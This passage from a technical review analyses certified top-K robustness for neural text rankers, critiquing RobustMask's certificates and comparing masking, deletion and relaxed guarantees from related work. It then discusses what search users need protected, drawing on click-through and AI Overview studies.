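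If two lists have margins of 0.45 and 0.42 at 60% masking, both can withstand one edited word (Δ = 0.40) but not two. If raising the masking rate to 90% lowers the margins to 0.25 and 0.05, the first list can withstand two edited words (Δ = 0.20), which doubles its certified radius. The second list loses its certificate because its margin is below the Δ of 0.10 for one edited word.

This explains a decline at high masking rates. At low rates, a valid test should certify almost nothing. With 10% masking, a 58-word passage has 52 visible words, and even one edit requires a margin of 0.90. As the masking rate increases, the share of certified lists should start near zero, rise, and then fall once the ranker has too few words to work with. *RobustMask* describes only a fall, which is another sign that its program doesn't use Δ alone.

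The paper also describes a version in which the copies vote on which of two documents is more relevant. The winner is protected only if its share of the votes exceeds 0.5 + Δ. For a 58-word passage, even a unanimous vote can't certify one edited word at 30% masking. It can certify one at 60% masking and six at 90%. A vote between places K and K+1 also doesn't cover the other tail documents, each of which would need its own vote.

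The table shows how much accuracy classifiers lose with masking, using results from Levine and Feizi on handwritten digits and from Zeng and colleagues on news article topics. The radius is the number of changes that the method certifies for at least half of all test items.

| Test | Share hidden | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 784 pixels | 87% | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
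| Digits, 784 pixels | 94% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| Digits, 784 pixels | 99% | 74.9% | 0 pixels |
| News topics | 40% | 96.2% | 1 word |
| News topics | 90% | 91.1% | 5 words |
| News topics | 95% | 85.8% | 5 words |

The news radii rely on the simplified β, so they may be slightly too high. In both cases, the radius eventually stops growing because the classifier makes too many mistakes on the little text it receives.

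The best masking rate depends on the task. News articles contain many clues to their topic, so a classifier can identify it from a few words. In short movie reviews, the sentiment may depend on one word, such as "love". On such reviews, Zeng and colleagues' model was 92.4% accurate with 30% of the words masked and 81.4% accurate with 80% masked. With 90% masked, it did no better than guessing.

One word can matter as much in search. Suppose an airline changes its route, and the author of a page about the flight replaces "Bergen" with "Oslo". The page is now relevant to the query "cheap flights Oslo", but a certified radius of one word keeps it out of the top K. CertDR avoids this as long as its synonym list doesn't pair Bergen with Oslo.

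Still, a guarantee that covers only one-word edits would have some value, because Karmakar and colleagues report that their one-word attacks succeed about half the time and leave the texts more than 97% similar to the originals.

### What the experiments show

The results on search quality don't depend on the proof. On the standard MS MARCO queries, the BERT ranker's MRR@10 was 34.3 without a defense, 34.0 with 30% masking, 34.1 with 60% masking, and 31.9 with CertDR. On TREC DL 2019, 60% masking lowered MRR@10 by 2.1 points, compared with 8.3 for CertDR, and raised nDCG@10 from 71.2 to 71.5.

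So the ranker handles gaps better than random synonyms, probably because it can detect a missing word, whereas a strange synonym may mislead it. Masking also seems to need fewer copies for everyday ranking. *RobustMask* tested 50, 100 and 200 copies per document and found little difference in MRR@10, but certificates would need many more copies.

*RobustMask* reports certifying 58% of lists at K = 10, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, but the two figures measure different things. The 9.5% allows for sampling error and for an attacker who replaces every word with a listed synonym. *RobustMask* doesn't state how many edited words a list had to withstand to count towards the 58%. The figures also come from different rankers. Even if the 58% came from a valid test, it wouldn't show that masking certifies six times as many lists as CertDR against the same attack.

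The abstract also says the method certifies over 20% of candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content. For a 58-word passage at 90% masking, a valid certificate against changes to 30% of the words needs a margin of 0.89. It's hard to believe a fifth of lists have a gap that large between places 10 and 11.

The attack tests are more informative. They used TREC DL 2019 and four attacks, including keyword stuffing and *PRADA*. "Semantic collisions" are generated passages that the ranker mistakes for relevant text, and PAT adds a short trigger text that fits in with its surroundings. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT at K = 10, in percent:

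| Attack | No defence | 30% masking | 60% masking | 90% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | 92.9 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 11.9 |
| Semantic collisions | 51.2 | 31.7 | 22.0 | 9.8 |
| PAT | 29.3 | 12.2 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| *PRADA* | 78.6 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 23.8 |

The paper's discussion makes clear that these numbers are attack success rates, so lower is better. The caption mislabels them as the "defense success rate", which would mean that the undefended ranker was the safest.

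Masking at 90% helped against all four attacks, and the drop in keyword stuffing's success rate is too large to be chance. Smaller differences mean little because the percentages seem to come from samples of 41 or 42 attacks, about one per query. The 11.9% figure is probably 5 out of 42, so one more success would add over two points.

*RobustMask* also claims to beat adversarial training, which trains the ranker on attacked examples. This is true at 90% masking but not always at lower rates. A ranker trained on PAT examples let through 57.1% of keyword-stuffing attacks, fewer than masking at 30%, and 31.0% of *PRADA* attacks, slightly fewer than masking at 60%. At K = 20, PAT succeeded 24.4% of the time with or without 90% masking.

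The best results against attacks therefore come from the highest masking rate, while the MS MARCO figures on search quality cover only 30% and 60%. This matters most for BGE, a bi-encoder that *RobustMask* tested as a second ranker. At 90% masking, none of the four attacks succeeded against it at K = 10. That could be excellent protection, or masking could leave too little text for any content, relevant or adversarial, to affect the ranker's scores. The paper doesn't report how well BGE ranks documents with masking.

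The introduction to *RobustMask* also reports that the method cuts the success rate of *PRADA* from 57.4% to 16.7%. The 57.4% is CertDR's rate on certified lists, which includes rises within the tail. The 16.7% matches none of the *PRADA* results in the paper's tables, so neither number is suitable for a direct comparison.

### When the attacker adds or removes words

Even with a correct proof, the certificate wouldn't cover many of the tested attacks. For attacks such as keyword stuffing, *RobustMask* put the new text at the front of the document and cut the same number of words from the end. At most 5% of the content is new, but every remaining word moves to a new position, and the proof counts edits position by position. Adding three words to the front of a 58-word passage can therefore count as 58 edits, for which Δ is 1. The fall from 92.9% to 11.9% shows how the ranker behaves in practice,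 but it isn't certified.

One way to handle such attacks is to delete words from the copies instead of masking them, as *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) does for text classifiers. It deletes each word independently with a fixed probability $p$ and closes the gaps. If an attacker inserts $R$ words anywhere in the text, a copy loses all of them with probability $p^R$, and what remains is an ordinary copy of the original.

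The argument carries over to relevance scores, although Huang and colleagues don't test rankers. If the original's smoothed score is $s$, inserting R words can raise it to at most

$$p^R s+(1-p^R)$$

With 90% deletion and a score of 0.30, inserting three words can raise the score to at most 0.49, replacing three to at most 0.57, and deleting three to at most 0.41.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, deletion did about as well as masking on short news texts and better on long ones. On satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, deletion had 92.1% accuracy and a median radius of eight edits, compared with 90.1% and seven for masking. Deletion certifies more kinds of edit, but it wasn't always better against actual insertion attacks. Under one such attack, a classifier of short news texts kept 67.9% accuracy with deletion and 77.3% with masking. Huang and colleagues think this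 is partly because deletion runs faster, which gave the attacker time to try about twice as many edits.

The bound also weakens quickly as the inserted text gets longer. At 90% deletion, a 15-word sentence could raise a score of 0.30 to as much as 0.86, so a list would need a very high score at place K to get a certificate against one added sentence.

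## What other promises about the top of a list can be proved?

A list gets no top-K robustness certificate if even one tail document might reach the top ten. Researchers have proved weaker guarantees for image classifiers, image search and recommender systems. Most of these guarantees rest on simple counting arguments that also work for documents.

In the following test case, K is 10, the ranker is pointwise, and a permitted edit can raise any document's score by up to 0.15 but can't lower it.

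| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

All documents below place 14 score 0.40 or less. Document 11 can reach 0.75, above document 10's 0.61, so the list gets no certificate.

If only one author edits a page, that page can push each of the others down by at most one place, so only document 10 can drop out of the top ten. The promises below matter more when several pages change at once, or when a single change moves many scores, as in an image classifier.

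### A named item stays in

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that return the k most likely labels for an image. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the k labels that the original classifier picks most often. The certificate guarantees that one particular label, normally the correct one, stays among the k.

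This promise keeps one item from the original top k there, but the other k − 1 places can go to any other items. Certified top-K robustness instead keeps out every item that started outside the top k. The two promises are equivalent only if every item in the original top k has a certificate, because those items then fill all k places.

Let $p_l$ be the share of noisy copies that get label $l$, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. Take the k strongest rivals of $l$, and let $p_{S_t}$ be the combined share of the t weakest among them. The certified radius $R$, the size of change that the label can withstand, is the solution of

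$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_l)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)=\min_{1\le t\le k}\frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t})+\frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The left-hand side is the lowest share that an attack of size $R$ can leave for label $l$. On the right, the fraction for each t is the most that the weakest of those t rivals can reach.

With k = 1, only the strongest rival matters, and the equation has the simple solution that Cohen and colleagues had already found. A larger k makes the attack harder because the attacker has to lift k rivals above the label, and each copy counts toward only one label. Suppose the correct label gets 40% of the copies, three rivals get 20% each, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. A change of 0.147 could bring the correct label and one rival to 29% each, so 0.147 is the radius for k = 1. Four labels can't have 29% each, so to push the correct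 label out of the top three, the attacker has to bring all four to 25%, which takes a change of at least 0.211.

For k above 1, the equation generally has no closed-form solution, so Jia and colleagues find $R$ by binary search. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The attacker could change an image by at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. That is enough to change one value by half its range, or all 150,528 values of a typical image by 0.0013 each. The correct label was certain to stay first for 46.6% of images, in the top three for 57.8%, and in the top five for 62.8%.

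Leino and Fredrikson object that this test needs the correct label, which is known for a benchmark image but not for a new photograph. A search engine has the same problem, since it doesn't know for certain which documents are relevant, but it can still certify a place. For a pointwise ranker, the document at place i stays in the top K if its score is higher than the (K − i + 1)-th highest score that tail documents can reach. In the test case, three tail documents would have to pass document 8 to push it out. The third-highest score that tail documents can reach is 0.65, which is below document 8's score of 0.70, so document 8 is safe. Document 9 isn't safe, because documents 11 and 12 can both pass its score of 0.62.

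Relevance scores don't have to add up to 1, so several tail documents can reach their highest possible scores at once. The improvement from 0.147 to 0.211 in the classifier example therefore has no equivalent for a pointwise ranker.

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) studies the same kind of image search as Kakizaki and colleagues, where the first result is the image whose vector is closest to the query's. It guarantees that if an attacker makes small changes to the query image, the first result will still show the same kind of product, though it may be a different image.

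Their test compares the nearest image of the right kind with the nearest image of any other kind. Let $d$ be the difference between the two distances. If an attack moves the query's vector by $s$, the right image can end up at most $s$ farther away and the wrong one at most $s$ nearer, so the result is safe as long as $s<d/2$. The method limits $s$ by averaging the vectors of many noisy copies. For vectors no longer than 1, the certified radius is

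$$R=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac12+\frac d8\Big)$$

With $d=0.4$ and $\sigma=1$, this gives 0.25. The calculation used 100,000 copies and took about three minutes per image. About 4% of the images still lost their certificates because of sampling error, compared with 14% with 10,000 copies. *RetrievalGuard* covers only the first result, while Kakizaki and colleagues' certified Recall@K covers the first K.

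### At least r of the K items stay

Another way to relax the promise is to require only that at least r of the original top K items stay in the top K.

At least r insiders are guaranteed to stay in the top K if the r-th best insider, after the worst attack, still scores more than the (K − r + 1)-th best outsider. If fewer than r stayed, at least K − r + 1 outsiders would be in the top K, and at least one of the r best insiders would be out. The weakest of those outsiders would then have to score at least as much as the missing insider, which the condition rules out.

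In the test case, the insiders' scores can't fall, so the comparison is:

| Insiders that must stay | Score of the last one needed | Outsiders that must be stopped | Highest score the last of them can reach | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 1st best | 0.75 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 2nd best | 0.73 | No |
| 8 | 0.70 | 3rd best | 0.65 | Yes |

The all-or-nothing certificate fails, but at least eight of the top ten documents will stay in the top ten even if every tail author edits at once. In the worst case, documents 11 and 12 replace documents 9 and 10.

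If authors in the top ten also edit their pages, eight of the ten documents are still guaranteed to stay, but which eight can change. Documents 9 and 10 could rise to 0.77 and 0.76, and documents 11 and 12 to 0.75 and 0.73, which would push out documents 7 and 8. If attackers could also lower the scores of documents in the top ten by up to 0.15, the guarantee would fall to six of ten.

A guarantee can withstand much larger edits if it allows a few of the top ten documents to drop out. Suppose that neighbouring documents around place 10 are 0.02 apart in score and that edits can raise every tail document's score by the same amount. All ten documents are guaranteed to stay only if that increase is below 0.02, the gap between places 10 and 11. At least eight stay if it is below 0.10, the gap between places 8 and 13, and at least five stay if it is below 0.22, the gap between places 5 and 16.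 Each additional document allowed to drop out adds two more 0.02 gaps to the margin.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, proved a guarantee of this kind for recommender systems, which use people's ratings to suggest films or products. The attacker registers up to e fake users, who can give any ratings they like. The number r of recommendations certain to survive is the "certified intersection size". The argument goes as follows:

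1. Draw many random samples of s users and train a separate recommender on each sample. Each one votes for a few items for a given user, by default just one, and the system recommends the N items with the most votes.
2. A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose samples include that user. If the samples are small, most of the votes are out of the attacker's reach.
3. This puts a lower limit on the votes an original item can keep and an upper limit on those an outsider can collect. It makes no difference what the fake ratings are or how the recommenders work.
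4. The outsiders have to share the attacker's votes. With one vote per recommender, the weakest of c outsiders can get at most 1/c of the votes that the c outsiders already had and the attacker's votes combined.
5. The counting rule then gives the largest r that is certain.

The experiments used three MovieLens datasets of film ratings, with 100,000 recommenders for each of the two smaller datasets and 1,000 for the largest. On the smallest, with 943 users and samples of 200, the default settings severely limit r. A recommender votes only for users in its sample, and one fake user would be in about 21% of the samples that include a given user. The other 79% of the votes could give eight original items at most 9.9% each, while the attacker could give three outsiders 7.0% each, so eight items can survive. Nine cannot be guaranteed, because nine original items could have at most 8.8% each and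 the attacker could give two outsiders 10.5% each.

The default settings can therefore certify at most eight of ten items against one fake user, however clear the real user's tastes are. With two fake users the maximum is six, with three it is five, and with eleven it is zero. To certify all ten against one fake user, each sample would have to contain at most 86 users, but smaller samples give each recommender less data to learn from.

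These maximums assume that the votes are spread evenly over exactly the items that survive, so typical values of r must be lower. *PORE* plots its measured results as certified precision, the share of the ten recommendations certain to be films from a hidden part of the user's own ratings. Certified precision falls as the number of fake users grows. On the largest dataset, with ten million ratings, a simpler method adapted from classifiers could certify nothing against even one fake user, while *PORE* still gave some protection.

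The ensemble loses little accuracy when nobody attacks. On the smallest dataset, with samples of 300 users, 33.3% of the items in its ten-item recommendation lists were among the users' hidden ratings, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender of the same type trained on all users.

However, a guarantee that eight of the top ten items will stay leaves two places open, so an attacker who needs only one to promote a product can succeed without violating it. *PORE* covers attacks that try to make the recommendations worse in general, and leaves attacks that promote a chosen product to future work. Certified top-K robustness is better suited to promotion attacks because it guarantees that no item from outside the top K can enter it.

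*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) applies the same kind of promise to saliency maps, which score every feature of an image, such as a pixel's colour value, by how much it affects a classifier's decision. Doctors have used these maps to highlight signs of eye disease. A small change to the image can alter the map without changing the classifier's answer, so the certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of the K most important features stay in the top K.

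Again, the method averages the scores over noisy copies. If $h_{[i]}$ is the i-th highest average and the attacker can change the image by at most $\rho$, at least i of the K features stay when

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]})-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)\ge h_{[2K-i]}$$

The formula has a factor of 2 because one feature may fall while another rises. It is slightly too cautious, since the counting rule only requires a comparison with place 2K − i + 1. For i = K, the formula compares the K-th feature with itself, so in practice it can never certify that all K features stay in the top K.

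The bound was useless with ordinary saliency maps. With the 50 noisy copies that the original method recommends, sampling error alone would require a gap of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 8,192 copies reduced this to about 0.06, but the certificates were still poor.

Levine and colleagues solved this by giving the most important features in each noisy copy a score of 1 and all others 0. A feature's average is then the share of copies in which it is among the most important, and the gaps between averages became wide enough for useful certificates on ImageNet. A text ranker could similarly score each altered copy of a document 1 if its relevance passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. This might widen the margin at place K, but it could also produce ties between good documents.

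The experiments also show that protecting a model's predicted labels doesn't necessarily protect its saliency maps. On handwritten digits, attacks on the saliency map of an ordinary classifier left 57.3% of the top features in place. Training the classifier to resist attacks on its predicted labels raised this only to 58.5%.

### Moving the boundary

A certificate can also fail because the boundary happens to fall between two nearly tied items. Leino and Fredrikson avoid this by letting the boundary move. Their "relaxed top-K robustness" requires the set of the k best labels to stay the same for at least one k from 1 to K. For a ranked list, a sufficient condition is

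$$\max_{1\le k\le K} m_k>g$$

where $m_k$ is the margin between places k and k + 1, and $g$ is the largest gain that an edit can give any document.

In the test case, the margin at place 10 is only 0.01, but the margin at place 5 is 0.17, which is more than 0.15. The search engine can therefore guarantee the top five, even if documents 6 to 10 change too, but it can't guarantee anything about the other five results it shows.

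Unlike the guarantee for a fixed K, the relaxed version can only get easier to satisfy as K grows.

Leino and Fredrikson compared ordinary robustness, which protects a single label, with their relaxed version on three image datasets. A result counts as correct if the certified set contains the true label. If the model can't certify any set, it gives no answer.

| Images | Largest set allowed | Certified and correct, single label | Certified and correct, relaxed | Refused, single label | Refused, relaxed |
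|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 3 | 74.9% | 90.8% | 20.4% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 28.1% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny-Imagenet | 5 | 22.4% | 27.7% | 63.9% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, because a set of three labels is more likely to contain the right one. Even without attacks, accuracy on the satellite images rose from 86.2% to 98.7%. But many of the sets make sense. The single-label model refused to answer for 39% of the images labelled "highway", and the relaxed model certified 72% of those images. The certified set often paired "highway" with another label that also fitted the picture, such as "annual crop" for a road through a field.

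The paper's method also lets the user specify which labels may be confused with each other. On the satellite images, allowing any label to be grouped with "highway" and "river" raised the certified accuracy from 74.9% to 79.8%. A search engine could likewise allow swaps between pages that give the same information, but it would first need a reliable way to identify them.

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that the original top k items all stay within the first $k_2$ places, where $k_2$ is at least k. This holds if the lowest score that any of the k items can fall to is at least as high as the $(k_2-k+1)$-th highest of the maximum scores that the other items can reach. At most $k_2-k$ other items can then rank above the lowest of the original k.

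In the test case, document 10 has a score of 0.61, and the best documents outside the top ten can reach 0.75, 0.73, 0.65 and 0.60. Only three of them can pass document 10, so the original ten are certain to stay within the first 13. If the next stage of a search system takes 13 documents, all ten will reach it. The promise is less useful to someone who reads only ten results.

Gu and colleagues tested their method on a type of heat map that shows which parts of a traffic sign a classifier relies on. For one "no entry" sign, they certified that the 15 most important points would stay the same if no pixel value changed by more than 0.0009, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack limited to changes of 0.002 replaced one of the 15 points, and an attack limited to 0.07 replaced 12. Across 200 signs, the smallest successful attack they found was typically about five times the certified limit, so the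 true limit lies between the two.

Allowing a few extra places strengthened the certificate considerably, but further places helped less and less. The method took about a minute per image on a small network with four convolutional layers, and Gu and colleagues say it doesn't yet scale to the networks that real vehicles use.

### Certificates against noise

Some top-K certificates involve no attacker. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) certifies places on leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes. With few votes, a model may appear in the top ten by luck. The certificate guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the model really belongs there.

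The method estimates the difference in strength between a model and each of its competitors, with error margins wide enough to cover all the comparisons at once. If $A$ competitors are clearly stronger, $B$ are clearly weaker, and there are $M$ models in total, then

$$1+A\le\text{true rank}\le M-B$$

A model is certain to be in the top K if $M-B\le K$, and certain to be outside it if $1+A>K$. Otherwise, its status is unresolved. For example, with 30 models, a model that is clearly stronger than 20 others must be in the top ten.

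Li and colleagues tested this on 81,150 votes from the Arena leaderboard, covering 30 models and ten types of task. Their method assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most of the results, so votes on one task provide information about others. With a fifth of the votes, it certified Gemini 2.5 Pro as a top-ten model for mathematics in 22% of trials, while analysing each task separately never did. With all the votes, both methods always certified it, and the separate analysis gave the narrower range of ranks.

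These certificates assume that the voters are honest. More votes shrink the error margins but don't account for manipulation, so a model with a valid statistical certificate could still lose its place to a handful of fake votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied manipulation and found that reversing three votes was enough to replace the leader of a 64-model leaderboard.

CertDR's certificates need one term to limit the effect of edits and another to allow for the random copies. A statistical method like Li and colleagues' might reduce the second term because it uses the variation seen in the data, while Hoeffding's inequality is based on the worst case. However, the statistical method's confidence level is an approximation that improves with more data, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of copies.

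The "unresolved" category would also be useful for text rankers because it could separate uncertified lists that a known edit can break from those whose robustness is still unknown.

### What it would take to certify documents this way

None of these papers tests its guarantee on a text ranker. Jia and colleagues named certified top-k ranking as an open problem in 2019, and CertDR provided a version for documents three years later, but its guarantee is that documents ranked outside the top k stay outside it.

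CertDR already calculates almost everything required to apply the counting rules. Its theorem shows that a tail document d scores at most $\bar f(q,d)+o_d$ after editing. If only tail documents change, at least r of the top K stay there when $\bar f(q,d_r)$ is larger than the (K − r + 1)-th highest of these bounds. The guarantee that all K stay within the first $k_2$ places uses the same numbers. Anyone with the scores from the 2022 experiments could compute both guarantees without running the ranker again.

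The test would have to cover sampling errors for all 100 candidates, which requires an allowance of 0.123 with 1,000 copies of each document. For example, with 58-word passages and a masking rate of 90%, each score can rise by up to 0.10 if every tail author changes one word, so the margin has to exceed 0.223. If consecutive scores near place 10 are 0.02 apart, the test can then guarantee four of the top ten. With 100,000 copies, the margin only has to exceed about 0.112, and the guarantee rises to seven. The standard certificate would fail in both cases.

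Long documents would benefit less. If an attacker may replace every word that has a synonym, $o_d$ can be close to 1 for most of the tail. The theorem then couldn't rule out dozens of documents reaching the top, so a rule that tolerates two or three newcomers wouldn't help.

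## What do people who use ranked results need protected?

Certified top-K robustness protects which pages are in the top K, regardless of their order. But order matters to readers, who click the first result several times as often as the third. Readers also have needs that keeping the same pages in the top K can't meet, such as protection from harmful pages that already rank high.

### Where readers look and click

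Wu and colleagues justify their focus on the top K with click rates of 36.4% for the first search result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth. They took these figures from Smart Insights, a marketing site. *Device-dependent click-through rate estimation in Google organic search results* (2024) traces the same figures for the first two results to a 2017 industry benchmark that researchers can no longer check.

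That paper has better-documented figures, which come from Google's records for one website in 2022. They cover 31.6 million appearances of the site's pages in search results and 416,386 clicks. People clicked on a page 9.28% of the time when it was in first place, 5.82% in second and 3.11% in third. Another site could have quite different rates.

A newer experiment tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google adds to many results pages. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up. When Google had a summary to show, people who saw it clicked unpaid links to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't see it. In a later article, Agarwal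 and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

The table compares click rates for the first three places. The last two rows cover searches where Google's summary would appear at the top of the page.

| What the figures count | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per appearance, one website, 2022 | 0.093 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| Clicks per search, summary hidden, 2026 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
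| Clicks per search, summary shown, 2026 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The levels aren't comparable between the two studies, but in both, first place gets roughly three to six times as many clicks as third. The summaries cut clicks by about half at all three places, so the remaining clicks are still concentrated at the top.

Summaries lower down the page made almost no difference to clicks, with 0.68 per search when people saw the summary and 0.69 when they didn't. Google chose where to put each summary, so these searches may also have been of a different kind from those with summaries higher up.

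*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) also found that the top left of the results page still attracts the most attention, and that people look through the ordinary links much as they did in earlier studies. But they engage significantly more with the AI-written content than with the links.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. The study wasn't an experiment, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the type of query and individual habits.

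The absolute rates in that study are probably too low. The researchers collected the results pages in April and counted a click only if the next page a person visited was among those results. If a page had dropped out of the results since March, a click on it would have looked like a visit to an unrelated site.

Many searches end without a click on a result. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which uses the same browsing records, reports that after about two-thirds of searches, people stayed on Google or left for another site without clicking a result. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an industry estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. For those searches, a ranking matters only through what people read on the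 results page or what a language model takes from the results to write its summary.

### How order affects choices and opinions

Click rates by place reflect both position and relevance, because the first result is often also the most relevant. Evidence in the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced a €2.42 billion fine against Google, helps separate the two effects. Moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The page was the same, so the change in position caused the drop.

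Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, studied how students used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often, as measured by an eye tracker, but clicked on the first much more often. The researchers then secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. Separate judges compared the results for relevance without knowing how Google had ranked them.

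On the swapped pages, the judges preferred the second result in 36 cases. Students clicked only on the first result in 10 of these cases and only on the second in 7. When the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only on the first in 15 cases and only on the second in 1. So students responded to relevance, but they also trusted the order enough to choose the worse result fairly often.

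On the reversed pages, the average place of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. If the students had kept choosing the same results, it would have moved to about 8.3, since a result at place 2 of 10 ends up at place 9. The students noticed something was wrong with the top results but only partly compensated by choosing lower ones. This part of the study had usable eye-tracking data for 16 students, five of whom saw reversed pages, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

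The order of results may also affect what people believe. In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson mention a finding that bias in search rankings can influence how people vote.

A top-K guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because reordering the top K is enough to bias a list. Suppose the first two results for a political query favour different candidates. If clicks depended only on position, the table's rates for searches without a summary would give the first page 0.23 clicks per search and the second 0.09. Swapping the two pages would reverse the advantage without changing the top-2 set. A certificate also wouldn't protect against a biased search engine, because the certificate covers only edits to documents.

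### Five needs

The people who use a ranked list, or depend on it, may need any of the following:

- No undeserving page gets into the top K.
- The best result stays first.
- Useful results keep their places.
- Harmful pages don't appear at all.
- Equally good pages get a fair share of attention.

The top-K guarantee is best at keeping undeserving pages out of the top K. Based on figures that Wu and colleagues cite, a page that climbs from 11th to first place raises its click rate by about 35 percentage points. A certificate rules out this jump for every permitted edit. However, it treats deserving and undeserving newcomers the same way, because relevance isn't part of the guarantee's definition.

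Passing the top-K test does not guarantee that the best result stays first. Take K = 5, with scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85 for documents A to E, and 0.60 for the document in sixth place. Only A is relevant. Permitted edits can raise any score by up to 0.10, which is enough to lift any of B to E above A, yet the list passes the test easily because its boundary margin is 0.25.

If B, C, D and E all get their best edits, their scores rise to 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and A drops to fifth place. The top five documents are still the same, but MRR@5 has fallen from 1 to 0.2 and nDCG@5 from 1 to 0.39.

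A pointwise ranker preserves the order within the top K if only tail authors edit, but authors in the top K have good reasons to edit too. In the click rates that Wu and colleagues use to justify protecting the top K, moving from second to first place adds 23.9 percentage points, while moving from place 11 to place 10 adds at most 2.2. The same rates therefore also support protecting the order within the top K.

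Setting K to 1 protects the first result's position, because the tail then includes every result that could overtake it. BERT got this certificate for about 15% of the lists in Wu and colleagues' tests. The certificate doesn't show that the first result is the best one.

A guarantee that no page can enter the top K also keeps the useful results there from being displaced, as long as nobody can lower their scores. Useful results below place K have no such protection, since other documents below K can still overtake them. This matters little on a results page, because the European Commission found that even the first result on the second page gets only about 1% of clicks. But if the next stage of a search system takes 30 documents, a useful page that falls from place 11 to place 41 never reaches that stage.

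Results can also lose attention while keeping their rank. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI summaries placed above the list drew attention away from the results. Gleason, Hu and colleagues (*Google the Gatekeeper*, 2023) studied 477,485 results pages from 1,756 people and found that several page features substantially increased clicks to Google's own sites. A guarantee about the ranked list doesn't cover what a search engine puts above or beside it.

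A valid top-K certificate can be the wrong guarantee for harmful pages. A page with dangerous medical advice can stay at place 7 without violating the certificate. If the page is at place 11, the certificate keeps it off the first page of results, but it may still get 10,000 of every million clicks. The search engine needs to identify and remove such pages based on their content, which a certificate of rank stability doesn't assess.

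The two measures can work together if the removal comes first. Suppose a search engine certifies a list at K = 10 and then removes the page at place 7. The page at place 11 moves up to place 10, and the new boundary falls between the pages that used to be at places 11 and 12. The old certificate doesn't cover that boundary, so the search engine has to test the list again.

Keeping the top-K set fixed can conflict with fairness to authors. At 2022 rates, two equally good pages in first and second place would have click rates of 9.28% and 5.82%. If the search engine alternated them, each would average 7.55%. Alternating pages within the top K doesn't change the set, but alternating the pages at places K and K+1 would put a page from the tail into the top K in every other search.

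The margin test partly limits this unfairness, because pages with nearly equal scores can't be on opposite sides of a certified boundary unless edits barely change scores. But the ranker's scores only estimate quality, so two equally useful pages can get very different scores, for example because one uses the same words as the query.

### Does the guarantee protect the wrong pages?

A certificate protects the pages already at the top whether or not they belong there. This may be the most serious objection to the approach, since a search engine's top result is often wrong.

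In the 2022 tests on web documents, the smoothed BERT ranker had an MRR@10 of 0.3635. Each query whose first result is labelled relevant scores 1 in that average, so at most about 36% of queries can have had such a result. Some of the other first results may also have been relevant, because MS MARCO labels very few documents per query. Still, a K = 1 certificate could easily protect a poor result against a better one.

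The guarantee applies to honest edits as well as to spammers' edits. A hospital page about which "analgesics" are safe in pregnancy might be in 11th place for the query "painkillers safe in pregnancy", with a score of 0.60, while the page in 10th place scores 0.75. The hospital's editor replaces "analgesics" with "painkillers" throughout because patients don't understand the technical word. If no permitted edit can add more than 0.10, the hospital's page reaches 0.70 at most and stays on the second page of results.

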